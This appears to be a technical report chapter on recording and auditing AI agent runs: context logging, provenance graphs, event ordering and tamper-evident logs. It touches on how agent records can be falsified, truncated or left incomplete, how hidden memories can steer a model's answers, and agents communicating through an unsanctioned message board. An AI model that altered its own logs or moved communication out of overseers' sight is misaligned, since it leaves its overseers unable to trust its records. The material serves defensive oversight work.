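The context field is needed even though the ticket, the order and the policy are all elsewhere in the trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes each step of an agent's trajectory using four kinds of information: the reasoning, the response or proposed action, the action taken, and what came back from the environment. With only these four for the refund run, an investigator would find the word "kettle" in the ticket and would probably blame the model for missing it, when in fact the harness had lost it.

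The relation between the two can be written as

cₜ = g(hₜ)

where hₜ is the full history of the run up to step t, cₜ is the context that the model received, and g is whatever the harness does to turn one into the other. The history alone doesn't determine the context. If g is a fixed rule, such as keeping the last 20 messages, a team can work out cₜ later, provided it has kept the right version of the harness. If g involves a model that writes a summary, running it again may produce a different summary. This time it might include the kettle, and the investigator would wrongly rule out the actual cause.

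The context can also contain text that isn't in the visible conversation. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) used a framework called TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments) to test how much such text matters. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results available for each question. In most runs, the harness inserted a short memory about the user just before the question, in a message that the user interface would not display.

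A memory that the user liked a particular publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. For one model, GPT-6 Luna, a memory naming a right-leaning publisher raised the share from 8% to 58%. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory seems to matter. Someone with only the question, the searches and the answer could not find the cause.

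TRACE runs inside Pi, an open-source harness that lets other software act before each model call and again once the request is ready to send. TRACE logs the complete context at the first point and the exact request at the second. It also logs tool definitions, tool calls, file changes, and how the harness selected, worded, inserted and modified each memory. The agent can't access the logging extension. These features make TRACE a good model for a harness recorder, although Hagar built it for controlled experiments, not customer service, and its list of logged data doesn't include permissions.

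Even the exact request may not contain the whole context. Some suppliers can keep the conversation on their own servers, so the harness may send only the newest message and a conversation ID. A recorder that copies only that request could miss nearly everything the model was given. The team can avoid this by having the harness send the full text each time, or reduce the problem by downloading the stored conversation after each call. Neither method captures instructions that the supplier adds itself.

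### OpenTelemetry's shared field names

AgentTrace, NovaFabric and TRACE each have their own format, which makes their records harder to combine. OpenTelemetry is developing common names. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation with a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that a typical run has one span for the agent as a whole, with a span beneath it for each model call and tool call.

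OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as it stood before its move in June 2026, covers many of the fields above. It defines attributes for the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. The recorder stores the system instructions, the tool definitions and the messages to and from the model only if developers opt in, and recording software may let users filter or truncate the instructions and messages.

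OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default, which makes sense for privacy. But a team that kept the default settings would have an entry for step 5 with only a model name and a count of 1,900 input tokens. The drop from 6,200 tokens at step 4 might lead someone to suspect that the context had been summarized, but they couldn't tell what the summary had left out.

The document also lacks a predefined operation for editing context or memory. Its list covers creating and invoking agents, several kinds of model call, retrieving documents and running tools. Developers may make up their own name for step 4, but another company's software won't recognise it. The span for an agent's invocation also has no attribute for permission.

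*NovaFabric* has the opposite default for model calls. It records the full text of model requests and replies at all four of its capture levels, including the one called "minimal". According to the design document, this breaks the project's own rule that full capture should be opt-in. NovaFabric always keeps the full result of a tool call made through MCP, but for some other routes it keeps only a hash unless the operator selects a higher level. The shop might therefore have the full order from step 2 or only a hash of it, depending on how a developer connected the lookup tool. The name of a setting is a poor guide to what gets recorded, so a team should read a few real entries.

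OpenTelemetry's conventions are also still changing. *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's website, directs readers to a separate repository for the AI conventions. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* dates the move to June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the general conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the new repository still labelled the AI conventions "Development" and had no official release.

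Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the supplier. The official advice is that existing recording software should keep its current version by default, so a company's records may well contain both old and new names. Each entry should include the version of the conventions it follows. Otherwise, a search for one name will miss every entry that uses the other.

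### Storing each passage once

The main objection to keeping every context in full is the space it takes. Suppose a run has 100 model calls and each one adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The first context has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the last 200,000. Storing them all whole takes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens

Only 2,000 tokens in each context are new. If the recorder stores each new piece once and lets later entries refer to it, the total is

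2,000 × 100 = 200,000 tokens

If each of n calls adds d tokens to the context, storing the full context at every call takes d × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Storing each addition once and sharing it between calls takes d × n tokens, which is smaller by a factor of (n + 1)/2, or 50.5 for this run of 100 calls. At roughly four bytes per token, sharing reduces the run's storage from about 40 megabytes to 0.8.

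The references also take up a little space. A common method is to name each piece by its hash. *NovaFabric* does this for stored payloads, using 32-byte hashes. If every entry lists all the pieces in its context, the run needs 5,050 references, or about 0.16 megabytes. It would need less if each entry pointed to the previous context and added only the new piece.

The recorder stores summaries the same way. After step 4 of the refund run, it stores the summary as a new piece, and the entry for step 5 points to that piece instead of the ticket. The ticket stays in storage because the entry for step 4 still points to it. The recorder must also keep the order of the pieces and any text the harness put between them, or an investigator can't rebuild the request exactly. The investigator can check the rebuilt version against a hash of the complete request, computed when the harness sends it.

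Sharing makes losing a piece more damaging. If the passage that opened the run is deleted, all 100 contexts lose their beginning. A program that clears out old data therefore has to check which entries still refer to a piece before removing it. When the law requires deletion anyway, the placeholder has to appear in every context that used the piece.

### How finely to divide a run

Teams also have to decide how much activity counts as one step. A coding agent can make many edits in a few seconds, and a full copy of the files after each one would be tedious to read. Dick and colleagues' recorder saves one snapshot of the files after the agent has made no edits for a set time, which the user can adjust. With the snapshot, it records the type, time and affected files of each edit.

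Suppose the recorder waits for two seconds without an edit before saving a snapshot, and the agent edits a file at 0, 0.5 and 1 second. The recorder saves one snapshot at about 3 seconds, with details of three edits. If the second edit deleted a safety check and the third put it back, the snapshot contains no sign of the deletion. That is harmless if nothing used the file between those two edits. But if the agent ran the program at 0.7 seconds, it ran a version that the record doesn't contain. A safer rule would be to save the snapshot early whenever another step is about to read or run the files.

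Splitting the record too finely also causes problems. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry moved away from logging each message of a conversation as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search and connect them. A single model call can also involve several network attempts, for instance when a connection fails and the software tries again. Older versions of *NovaFabric* stored these attempts as separate calls, which inflated the number of model calls in the record. Newer versions label them as attempts, give them a shared identifier, and count the call once.

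The attempts are still worth keeping, because if the payment at step 6 times out and the harness retries it, the two attempts could issue two refunds. Each call should have one entry, with its attempts listed underneath.

A reasonable rule is to write an entry for every operation that changes what a later model call will receive or changes anything outside the run. Finer events can go beneath the entry they belong to. Under this rule, step 4 of the refund run gets its own entry, even though the harness performs step 5 straight after it. If a developer merged the two steps as "prepare context and call model", the entry would have the full ticket as its input and a $1,280 refund as its output, but it wouldn't show where in between the kettle was lost.

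## Linking steps into a chain of who did what to what

Even with complete entries, the log of the six-step refund run only lists the steps in time order. The order lookup at step 2 comes just before the policy search at step 3, but the search didn't use the lookup's result. The model requested both at step 1, and the harness could have run the search first. The ticket arrived before step 1 and affected the refund at step 5, but only through the summary that the harness wrote at step 4. An entry's position in the list therefore doesn't show which earlier entries it depended on, and an investigator reading the list has to guess.

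A provenance graph records how steps and data are linked, so no one has to guess. It has a node for each step and each piece of data, and a labelled link for each relation between them, such as "step 5 used the summary".

### The W3C vocabulary and its use for agents

A widely used vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in April 2013, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing documents and data. W3C's *PROV-DM*, the part that defines the vocabulary, has three basic types:

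- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for another agent's activity.

A PROV agent can be a person, a company or a piece of software, so the customer, the shop and the AI agent would all count. At step 4 of the refund run, the summarising activity used the ticket, the order and the policy, and generated the summary. Version 2.3 of the summariser was responsible for the activity. These are the parts of output = f(input, context), with a link for each.

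In PROV, an entity can't affect an activity before the activity starts to use it, so investigators can rule out any direct effect on a step from an item it never used. But an item that a step did use didn't necessarily affect what the step produced. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but few people would say that the painting derives from that paint. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides when one thing derives from another. That is manageable for a painting, but a model's context may contain thousands of words that had no effect on the output, and the output seldom shows which words those are.

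Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to language models in *PROV-AGENT*. They added types for AI agents, tool executions and model invocations, and linked each invocation to its prompt, its response, and the model and its settings. They applied the scheme to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors report on the print, a physics model explores options for the coming layers, and an analysis program scores them. The agent then uses GPT-4o to choose one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice can spread through a print with thousands of layers.

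An engineer can use the graph to trace a surprising decision on layer 2 back through the tool to the exact prompt and response, and forward to the later decisions it influenced. Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They demonstrated which queries the graph supports but did not measure how often those queries lead engineers to the right fault.

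One of these queries traces a faulty decision backwards "to find the cause". It returns everything upstream, which at layer 500 includes 499 earlier decisions, so someone still has to work out which of them was wrong.

### Influence without support

The links in PROV record how data was produced, but not whether the data was a good reason for what the agent did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, proposes a graph that covers both.

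The nodes are evidence units, execution units and actors. An evidence unit, such as a document, tool output, memory item or claim, has content that someone can compare with other content. An execution unit is an event that someone or something carried out at a particular time. A log line for a tool call therefore becomes two nodes, one for the call and one for its output. Nine relations connect the nodes.

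| Relation | Holds when | Example from the refund run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Step 5 used the summary | Harness log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Step 4 generated the summary | Harness log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The total refunded on the order went from $0 to $1,280 | Log if the store keeps versions, otherwise inference |
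| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The payment request triggered step 6 | Log if the harness starts the step on an event, otherwise inference |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently if an item or earlier step had been absent or different | Step 5 may depend on the laptop's line in the order | Experiment, or tracking how information flows |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The summary derives from the ticket | Comparing contents, or the agent's word |
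| Support | One item's content gives good reason to accept a claim, or to think a step was justified | The policy supports "damaged goods get a full refund" | Judgement, or the agent's word |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | An email saying "the laptop is fine" would contradict a claim that both items were damaged | Judgement, or the agent's word |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of sufficient authority means that nobody should rely on a claim, memory or planned step any more | The same email, if it came later, would invalidate that claim | Judgement, or the agent's word |

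The last column matters most to anyone planning a recorder. A harness can log every Use and Generate link as it runs, but no log can contain a Depend-on link, because that link is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. For a Support link, a person or a model has to read both contents and decide, against a standard fixed in advance, whether one supports the other. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link with its origin: instrumented if the software emitted it, inferred if someone judged it afterwards, and declared if the agent asserted it. A citation in an agent's answer is only a declared link, and the cited page may not support the claim.

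Wang and colleagues record time as an attribute of the nodes rather than adding "came after" to the nine link types, so that nobody mistakes two adjacent steps for cause and effect. If two steps have no link between them, nobody has established one, but one may still exist.

Their central distinction is between influencing a decision and justifying it. If someone reruns step 5 without the laptop's line in the summary and the refund drops to $40, the order lookup clearly influenced the amount. But the order only lists what the customer bought. It gives no reason to think the laptop arrived damaged, and a refund of $1,280 is right only if both items did. The correct record is therefore Depend-on without Support. An investigator who mistook influence for justification would see nothing wrong with the run, because the agent looked up the order and based the refund on it.

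Evidence can also support an action without influencing it. The original ticket supports a $40 refund whether or not the model ever learned which item was damaged. Conversely, a false memory, such as "this customer has already returned everything", could trigger a payment without supporting it. When someone discovers the error, they add Contradict and Invalidate links but keep the Trigger link, because the memory did trigger the payment.

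For questions of justification, Wang and colleagues define a smaller graph, which they call evidence tracing. If G is the full graph, their projection π works like this:

π(G) = the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links of G, plus new "support-candidate" links

The projection discards Use, Generate, Update, Trigger and Depend-on links. It adds a support-candidate link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim through at least one step. The link is only a candidate because nobody has yet judged whether the item supports or invalidates the claim. In the worked example, an agent combines a retrieved passage with a memory item to form a claim, bases a tool call on the claim, and answers from the tool's output. New evidence then contradicts the memory. The projection keeps seven of the example's 20 links and adds four candidates. One candidate runs from the memory to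 the final answer, so an auditor can see that discredited information may have reached the answer. But the smaller graph no longer shows that the claim triggered the tool call.

The projection keeps a step only if some item supports or invalidates it, and it draws candidate links only to claims. In the refund run, if nobody finds support for the $1,280 payment, the smaller graph leaves out step 6. An auditor looking for unjustified actions therefore needs to compare the smaller graph with a list of all actions from the full graph. The smaller graph also leaves out the summariser. It keeps the link from ticket to summary, but not the software version or the step that made the summary, and an engineer needs both to fix the fault.

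### The refund run as a graph

With only Use and Generate links, the graph of the refund run is as follows:

- Step 1 used the shop's instructions, the tool definitions and the ticket. It generated a request for the order and a request for the policy.
- Step 2 used the order request and generated the order details.
- Step 3 used the policy request and generated the policy text.
- Step 4 used the ticket, the order details, the policy text and an instruction to summarise. It generated the summary.
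- Step 5 used the shop's instructions, the tool definitions and the summary. It generated the stated reason and the payment request.
- Step 6 used the payment request and generated the payment confirmation.

An item's ancestors are everything you reach by following these links backwards. From the payment request, the links lead to step 5 and the three things it used. The summary leads on to step 4 and its four inputs, and the order and policy lead to steps 2 and 3, then to the two requests, and finally to step 1. The ancestors are therefore five steps and nine pieces of data, which is everything that happened before step 5 produced its output, so tracing them doesn't rule out any possible causes.

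This is bound to happen with a language model. The harness supplies the whole context to the call, so it can only record that the call used all of it. If the context contained items x₁ to xₖ, then

ancestors(output) = the call itself, x₁, …, xₖ, and all of their ancestors

In a run of 100 calls where the harness never trims anything, the choice at call 100 has all 99 earlier calls among its ancestors.

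The graph does rule out anything off these paths. A shop's harness may be handling 30 tickets at once, with their entries mixed in the log, and following the links for one ticket immediately excludes the other 29. It also excludes any document that the harness dropped before a model read it. These exclusions are only as reliable as the record of what each step used. If the supplier adds hidden instructions to the context, for example, the graph wrongly leaves them out.

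The ticket is an ancestor of the payment request even though the crucial word in the ticket never reached the request. An investigator can at least use the links to see which contents to compare, in this case those of the ticket and the summary, which one Derive link connects.

### Recording links between fields

A team can try to narrow the set of ancestors by linking individual fields instead of whole documents. This works well in ordinary code. The software labels each value with its source, and every operation passes the labels on. If the code adds $40 and $1,240, the sum carries the labels of both prices. Security researchers call this taint tracking, because they mostly use it to follow untrusted data.

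A model call breaks the chain. Any part of the context might have influenced any word of the output, so the only safe rule is

labels(output) = labels(x₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(xₖ)

where ∪ means "combined with". Every output then carries every label in the context, and the team has the full set of ancestors again. Splitting the data more finely only makes the graph bigger. If each of 100 calls adds one tool result and reads all the earlier ones, the graph needs 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 Use links for those results. With 20 fields in each result it needs 99,000, and it still rules nothing out.

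Software can look for matching text instead. The order number 5520 in the payment request also appears in the summary, so it probably came from there. But the amount, $1,280, appears nowhere in the context, because the model added up the prices. Matching also fails when the model paraphrases. Wang and colleagues describe a system called NeuroTaint, which analyzes the trace after the run and is meant to follow influence through summaries and inferences as well. Its links are inferred, so an investigator should treat them as leads.

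A more reliable solution is to avoid passing important values through the model. The payment tool could accept a list of item numbers and look up the prices itself. The record would then link the $1,280 to exactly two price fields. It would still not explain why the model listed the laptop, but that is a smaller question. CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, also separates the agent's choice of actions from the data that passes through them. The drawback is less flexibility, since the shop's agent could no longer offer $10 off for a scratched kettle unless somebody built that option into the tool.

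Wang and colleagues say that finer tracing takes more storage, complicates logging, exposes private data and makes more work for annotators, but they give no figures. They recommend logging whole steps and putting resources into being able to rerun them, but elsewhere they say that tool-using agents need provenance for each parameter. A sensible compromise is to track fields for the few arguments that can do harm, such as an amount or a recipient, wherever ordinary code handles them. For everything that goes through the model, finding out which items made a difference takes experiments, at least one for each suspected link.

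### Several agents at once

In the refund run, a ticket-sorting agent (run 200) started the refund agent (run 208). Recorders usually link such runs with parent and child spans. The first program passes an identifier with its request, and the second attaches it to everything it logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* describes OpenTelemetry-based tools that connect workflows, agents, models and tools this way.

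A parent link identifies what started a piece of work, but not where its information came from. Suppose the sorting agent also starts a stock-checking agent, which tells the refund agent that kettles are out of stock. Parent links connect both agents to run 200 but not to each other, so only a record of the message can show that information passed between them.

Each message needs its own identifier, which the sender and receiver both record. Wang and colleagues would also log the message's sender and receiver, their roles, its content, any evidence it cites, the task it delegates, and whether anyone has verified it. The log should also record when the message enters the receiver's context, because a message can reach an agent's inbox without ever reaching its model.

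PROV has a link for delegation, under which the agent that delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Wang and colleagues' nine relations don't include one, though they mention authorisation and responsibility as relations they might still need. A team that uses their graph therefore has to record the permission in the entry for the step.

Time stamps are less reliable when agents run on different machines. Suppose a fraud-checking agent put a hold on the customer's account at 10:14:08.0 by its own clock, and the refund agent's harness sent the context for step 5 at 10:14:09.0 by another clock. The refund agent seems to have ignored a hold that was already a second old. But if each clock can be wrong by up to ε seconds, the true gap is between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε seconds. If the clocks are accurate to 0.05 seconds, the hold came first by at least 0.9 seconds, but if they can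 be off by a second, it could have come a second after the context.

Even then, the refund agent can't have ignored something it never heard about. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that doesn't need clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in these cases:

- a and b belong to the same sequence of steps, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
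- There is an event x such that a → x and x → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a is true, events a and b are concurrent, whatever their time stamps. An agent that runs several tools in parallel counts as several sequences. In the example, no message about the hold reached the refund agent before step 5, so the hold and the choice of refund are concurrent. The problem is how the shop connected its agents.

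Lamport also showed how to number events consistently with this order. Each agent keeps a counter, adds one for every step, and attaches the number to its messages. An agent that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's number. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a can also have the lower number when a → b is false, so investigators should still look for a path of messages from a to b. Even a path shows only that a could have influenced b, just as an item's presence in the context shows only that the model could have used it.

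Messages can also reveal clock errors. If a log shows an agent receiving a message 0.6 seconds before it was sent, the two agents' clocks disagree by at least 0.6 seconds. *Constraints of the PROV data model*, a companion specification to PROV, defines checks of this general kind to make sure that a record "represents a consistent history".

Lamport's order has gaps wherever messages go unrecorded. His paper gives the example of a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The computers have no record of the call and may put the second request first. Agents can also pass information in many ways without sending each other messages. One may write to a shared file that another reads an hour later, and each recorder logs only its own agent's action. Software can link the two entries if both include the file's location and a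 hash of its contents. It can't do so if one agent wrote the file from a command line that nobody recorded, or if the agents communicate in a way nobody planned, like those that used an unsanctioned message board during a test (discussed in a later section). The two agents then look concurrent even though one was following the other.

### Grouping steps so that a person can follow them

A graph with thousands of nodes can be correct but too large for a person to follow. A run is easier to understand as a few larger actions: the agent fetched the order and the policy, the harness shortened the context, the model chose a refund, and the tool paid it. PROV supports this because a record can state that one thing derives from another and separately give the activity, usage and generation behind that statement. A viewer can therefore show these four actions as boxes and let the reader open each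 one for detail.

Different readers need the record grouped in different ways. W3C illustrates PROV with two histories of one of its own documents, one following the editor and contributors and the other following the publication requests that an auditor would check. Likewise, a shop manager may want the refund run grouped around permissions and payments, while an engineer may want it grouped by software component.

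Grouping steps can create links that never existed. If steps 2 and 3 share a box marked "fetch order and policy", the box takes in two requests and produces an order and a policy, so the policy seems to depend on the order request. Grouping by component can also create loops. If steps 1 and 5 share a box because the main model performed both, that box leads to the summariser and the summariser leads back to it, so the reader can't tell which came first. The remedy is to avoid any group that a path leaves and later re-enters.

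The more familiar danger is that the box hides the fault. A viewer that combines steps 4 and 5 hides the loss of the word "kettle", just as a recorder that never separated them would, but the reader can still open the viewer's box to see the separate steps. Souza and colleagues' diagram of the 3D printer is a harmless example. It shows two layers out of possibly thousands and omits where each task ran and how busy the machine was, although the database contains both. These omissions make the diagram readable, but someone investigating whether an overloaded computer had delayed a decision would need a diagram that includes those details.

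Some steps should stay visible by default, including any that shorten or rewrite information, change something outside the run, or fail. Twenty successful file reads can go in one box with little risk, provided the box shows the count.

A box's title should describe only what the agent did. In steps 1 to 3, the agent read the ticket and fetched two documents, so "Fetched order and policy" is accurate. "Verified the customer's claim" would be misleading because the agent didn't verify anything. If a model writes the titles, the viewer should mark them as inferred. PROV can also record who or what produced the grouping, because a PROV bundle is a named set of provenance statements that has its own provenance.

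Even careful annotators will draw different graphs of the same run. According to Wang and colleagues, they may disagree about how finely to divide the run, whether an unnecessary document in the context counts as a dependency, and whether an observation or an earlier plan triggered a step. A team that scores investigators against a single reference graph may therefore penalise a reasonable answer. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, or scoring each link separately and giving less weight to those that annotators dispute. Use and Generate links don't depend on annotators' agreement, because anyone can check them against the log, so the team should report scores for those links separately.

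## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

Checking links against the log helps only if the log is correct. A log needs three properties, and a technique that protects one may not protect the others.

- Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since the recorder wrote it. It fails if someone later edits the $1,280 refund to read $40.
- Completeness means that no entry is missing. It fails if the recorder never logged the summary at step 4, or if someone deleted that entry.
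- Truth at capture means that each entry matched the event when the recorder wrote it. It fails if the harness logs a $40 refund while sending $1,280.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that financial auditors make a similar distinction. They check that the transactions in the books took place, and separately that the books contain every transaction.

### Chaining the entries together

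The usual protection for integrity is a hash chain. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. These are the last three steps of the refund run:

| Entry | Stored hash |
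|---|---|
| r₁: the harness writes the summary | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) |
| r₂: the model requests a $1,280 refund | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) |
| r₃: the payment tool sends $1,280 | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) |

Suppose someone edits r₂ so that the model seems to have requested $40. The hash of the edited entry no longer matches h₂. If they replace h₂ with a matching value, the third entry fails because its hash depends on the old h₂. If they also replace h₃, the whole chain is consistent again. Cutting off the end is even easier to miss. If someone removes r₃ and h₃, the record no longer shows the payment, but the first two entries still pass every check.

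Both changes can be detected if someone else has a copy of h₃. For example, the shop could send its latest hash to its accountant every hour. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this on a chain of 600 entries. A chain cut to 550 or 350 entries still looks valid on its own. A separate copy of the hash at entry 400 revealed the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550, because it covered only the first 400 entries.

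### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one entry against the accountant's hash, an auditor needs every entry that follows it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. In a tree of eight entries, the auditor can confirm that entry 3 belongs using three other hashes, those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. Checking one entry in a tree of N takes about log₂ N hashes, so a tree of a million entries requires 20, or 640 bytes. The auditor can therefore check one refund without seeing other customers' data. According to *Right to History* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, already uses Merkle trees.

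A membership proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but not that the tree contains every event. The root may not even determine the number of entries. *NovaFabric* used to fill a row with an odd number of items by repeating the last one, so the entries a, b, c gave the same root as a, b, c, c. It now stores every root with the size of its tree.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner combined these techniques in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Their recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every 100, links each root to the previous one, and publishes the linked roots on a blockchain. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000. The chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed those at the final entry, while the trees detected them all. Only the published roots exposed a fork, in which an operator shows different people two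 versions of the log, each internally consistent.

The recorder added a median of 48 microseconds per event. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of entries are still unprotected at any moment.

Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits. Companies that can agree in advance on a timestamping service or a public log may find that cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The service or log needs to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the append-only log itself, everyone still has to trust the operator.

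### Signatures and attested hardware

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved an entry. It stops people without the key from forging entries, but anyone who controls the key can still sign a false one. In Sharif's draft, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key.

Even an honest signer can sign an inaccurate entry. Zhou found that one adapter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined the parts of a command with spaces before hashing it. A command to delete one file named "old report" would then have the same hash as a command to delete two files named "old" and "report". The signature would be valid, but nobody could tell from the entry which command the agent had requested.

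Attested hardware can help ensure that events are recorded accurately in the first place. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that can produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. An investigator can compare this statement with a published version of the recorder. This makes it harder for an operator to swap in a version that falsifies records, though it doesn't prove that the recorder's code is correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attested hardware for future work and warn that attackers might still compromise the attestation key, which signs the statement.

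*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate "witness" programs that keep their signing keys in such hardware and number the events on each channel. If a witness's log goes from event 41 to event 43, an investigator knows that event 42 is missing. The numbering can't reveal missing events on channels that no witness watches.

| Measure | Integrity | Completeness | Truth at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Exposes edits, if someone else holds a later hash | Exposes deletions up to that hash | No help |
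| Merkle tree | Gives short proofs against a root held elsewhere | No help with events that never reached it | No help |
| Signature | Exposes edits by anyone without the key | No help | Shows who vouched for the entry |
| Write-once storage | Blocks edits for a set period | Keeps whatever reached it | No help |
| Attested hardware | Protects the signing key | Helps if every action must pass through it | Shows which program wrote the entry |
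| Second, independent record | Exposes differences between the two | Exposes events that only one of them has | Exposes entries that the other contradicts |

### Why one record is not enough

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the program that writes the record is unreliable. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

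Records can also lose events without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, as released. It accepts one tool call at a time, so when the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, without saving the reply or the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across all the agents tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader.

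Close reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered ones. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

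Keeping a second record worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, then compared the two records. They counted entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as fabrications. On runs with GPT-5.5, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The result is more convincing because the researchers fixed their rules before collecting the runs. However, they made the alterations themselves and ran the agents in a sandbox where the outside log could capture the traffic. The method would probably miss more at a company whose agents have other routes to the outside world.

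Zhao argues that no amount of signing can replace the second record. Suppose that in one month an agent sends emails a and b, both with a person's approval. In an alternative version of that month, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log, including its chains and signatures, is the same in both cases, so any test that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. Such a test therefore can't confirm that a person approved every email.

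The argument assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of whoever runs the agent. Even then, a mismatch may not be enough to establish what happened. In Zhao's invented case, a signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway recorded four. The extra email may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and neither record shows which.

The choice of second record depends on what the team is worried about missing. For example, the team could use a network record of the summariser's model call to confirm the summary that left out the kettle, but not the payment gateway's records, which don't include that call.

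### Keeping the agent away from the recorder

Two records offer little protection if the agent can change both or use the key that signs them. The recorder should therefore run under a different account from the agent, preferably on a different machine. The harness needs a credential that lets it add entries but not read, edit or delete them, and the signing key should be kept where neither the agent nor the harness can reach it. Ideally, different people should administer the agent and the log.

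*NovaFabric* lacks this separation, so the program under observation can write to the folder that holds its own record. Since version 0.107, NovaFabric has treated that folder as untrusted once the run ends. It removes certain suspicious files, notes the removal, and fails the record at verification. These checks can reveal tampering, but separate storage would have kept the program out of the folder.

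Separation cannot keep new entries trustworthy once an intruder controls the recorder's whole machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues take this limit from Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 work. Hashes that the recorder stored elsewhere before the break-in still protect the earlier entries.

Ordinary failures, such as a full disk, can also lose evidence. If NovaFabric can't save an event, it lets the agent continue and records the loss in a separate file. Zhou's system instead saves each decision to disk before the agent may act, with a median delay of about 85 milliseconds. Sharif asks for a recovery entry after a crash and a closing entry that should include the number of records. If the closing entry is missing, an investigator knows the agent crashed or someone cut the log short.

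### What current systems provide

Few existing systems go this far. Wang and colleagues grade traces as merely logged, tamper-evident or attested. They report no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared, including AgentTrace and PROV-AGENT. Systems with these protections may still exist, because a description can leave out a feature and the survey covers a curated selection.

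Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no such record, and three kept only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. A language model read the code and had to quote the relevant lines. A second company's model also found no framework with a record that outsiders could check independently.

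NovaFabric has working local signatures and a Merkle log, and it supports write-once cloud storage, but operators have to switch sealing on. The Merkle root that accompanies a record is neither signed nor externally witnessed, and a separate ledger meant to anchor records externally so far anchors them only locally. NovaFabric's verifier distinguishes "intact" from "trusted". For example, it labels a timestamp "unanchored" if the user hasn't named an authority to check it against, because anyone can set up a timestamping service and sign any time they like.

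Sharif's draft proposal requires a hash chain but only recommends storing a hash of each session in a separate append-only system. A company that skips the recommendation could meet every requirement and still rewrite its whole log unnoticed.

### Deleting data from a record that nobody may change

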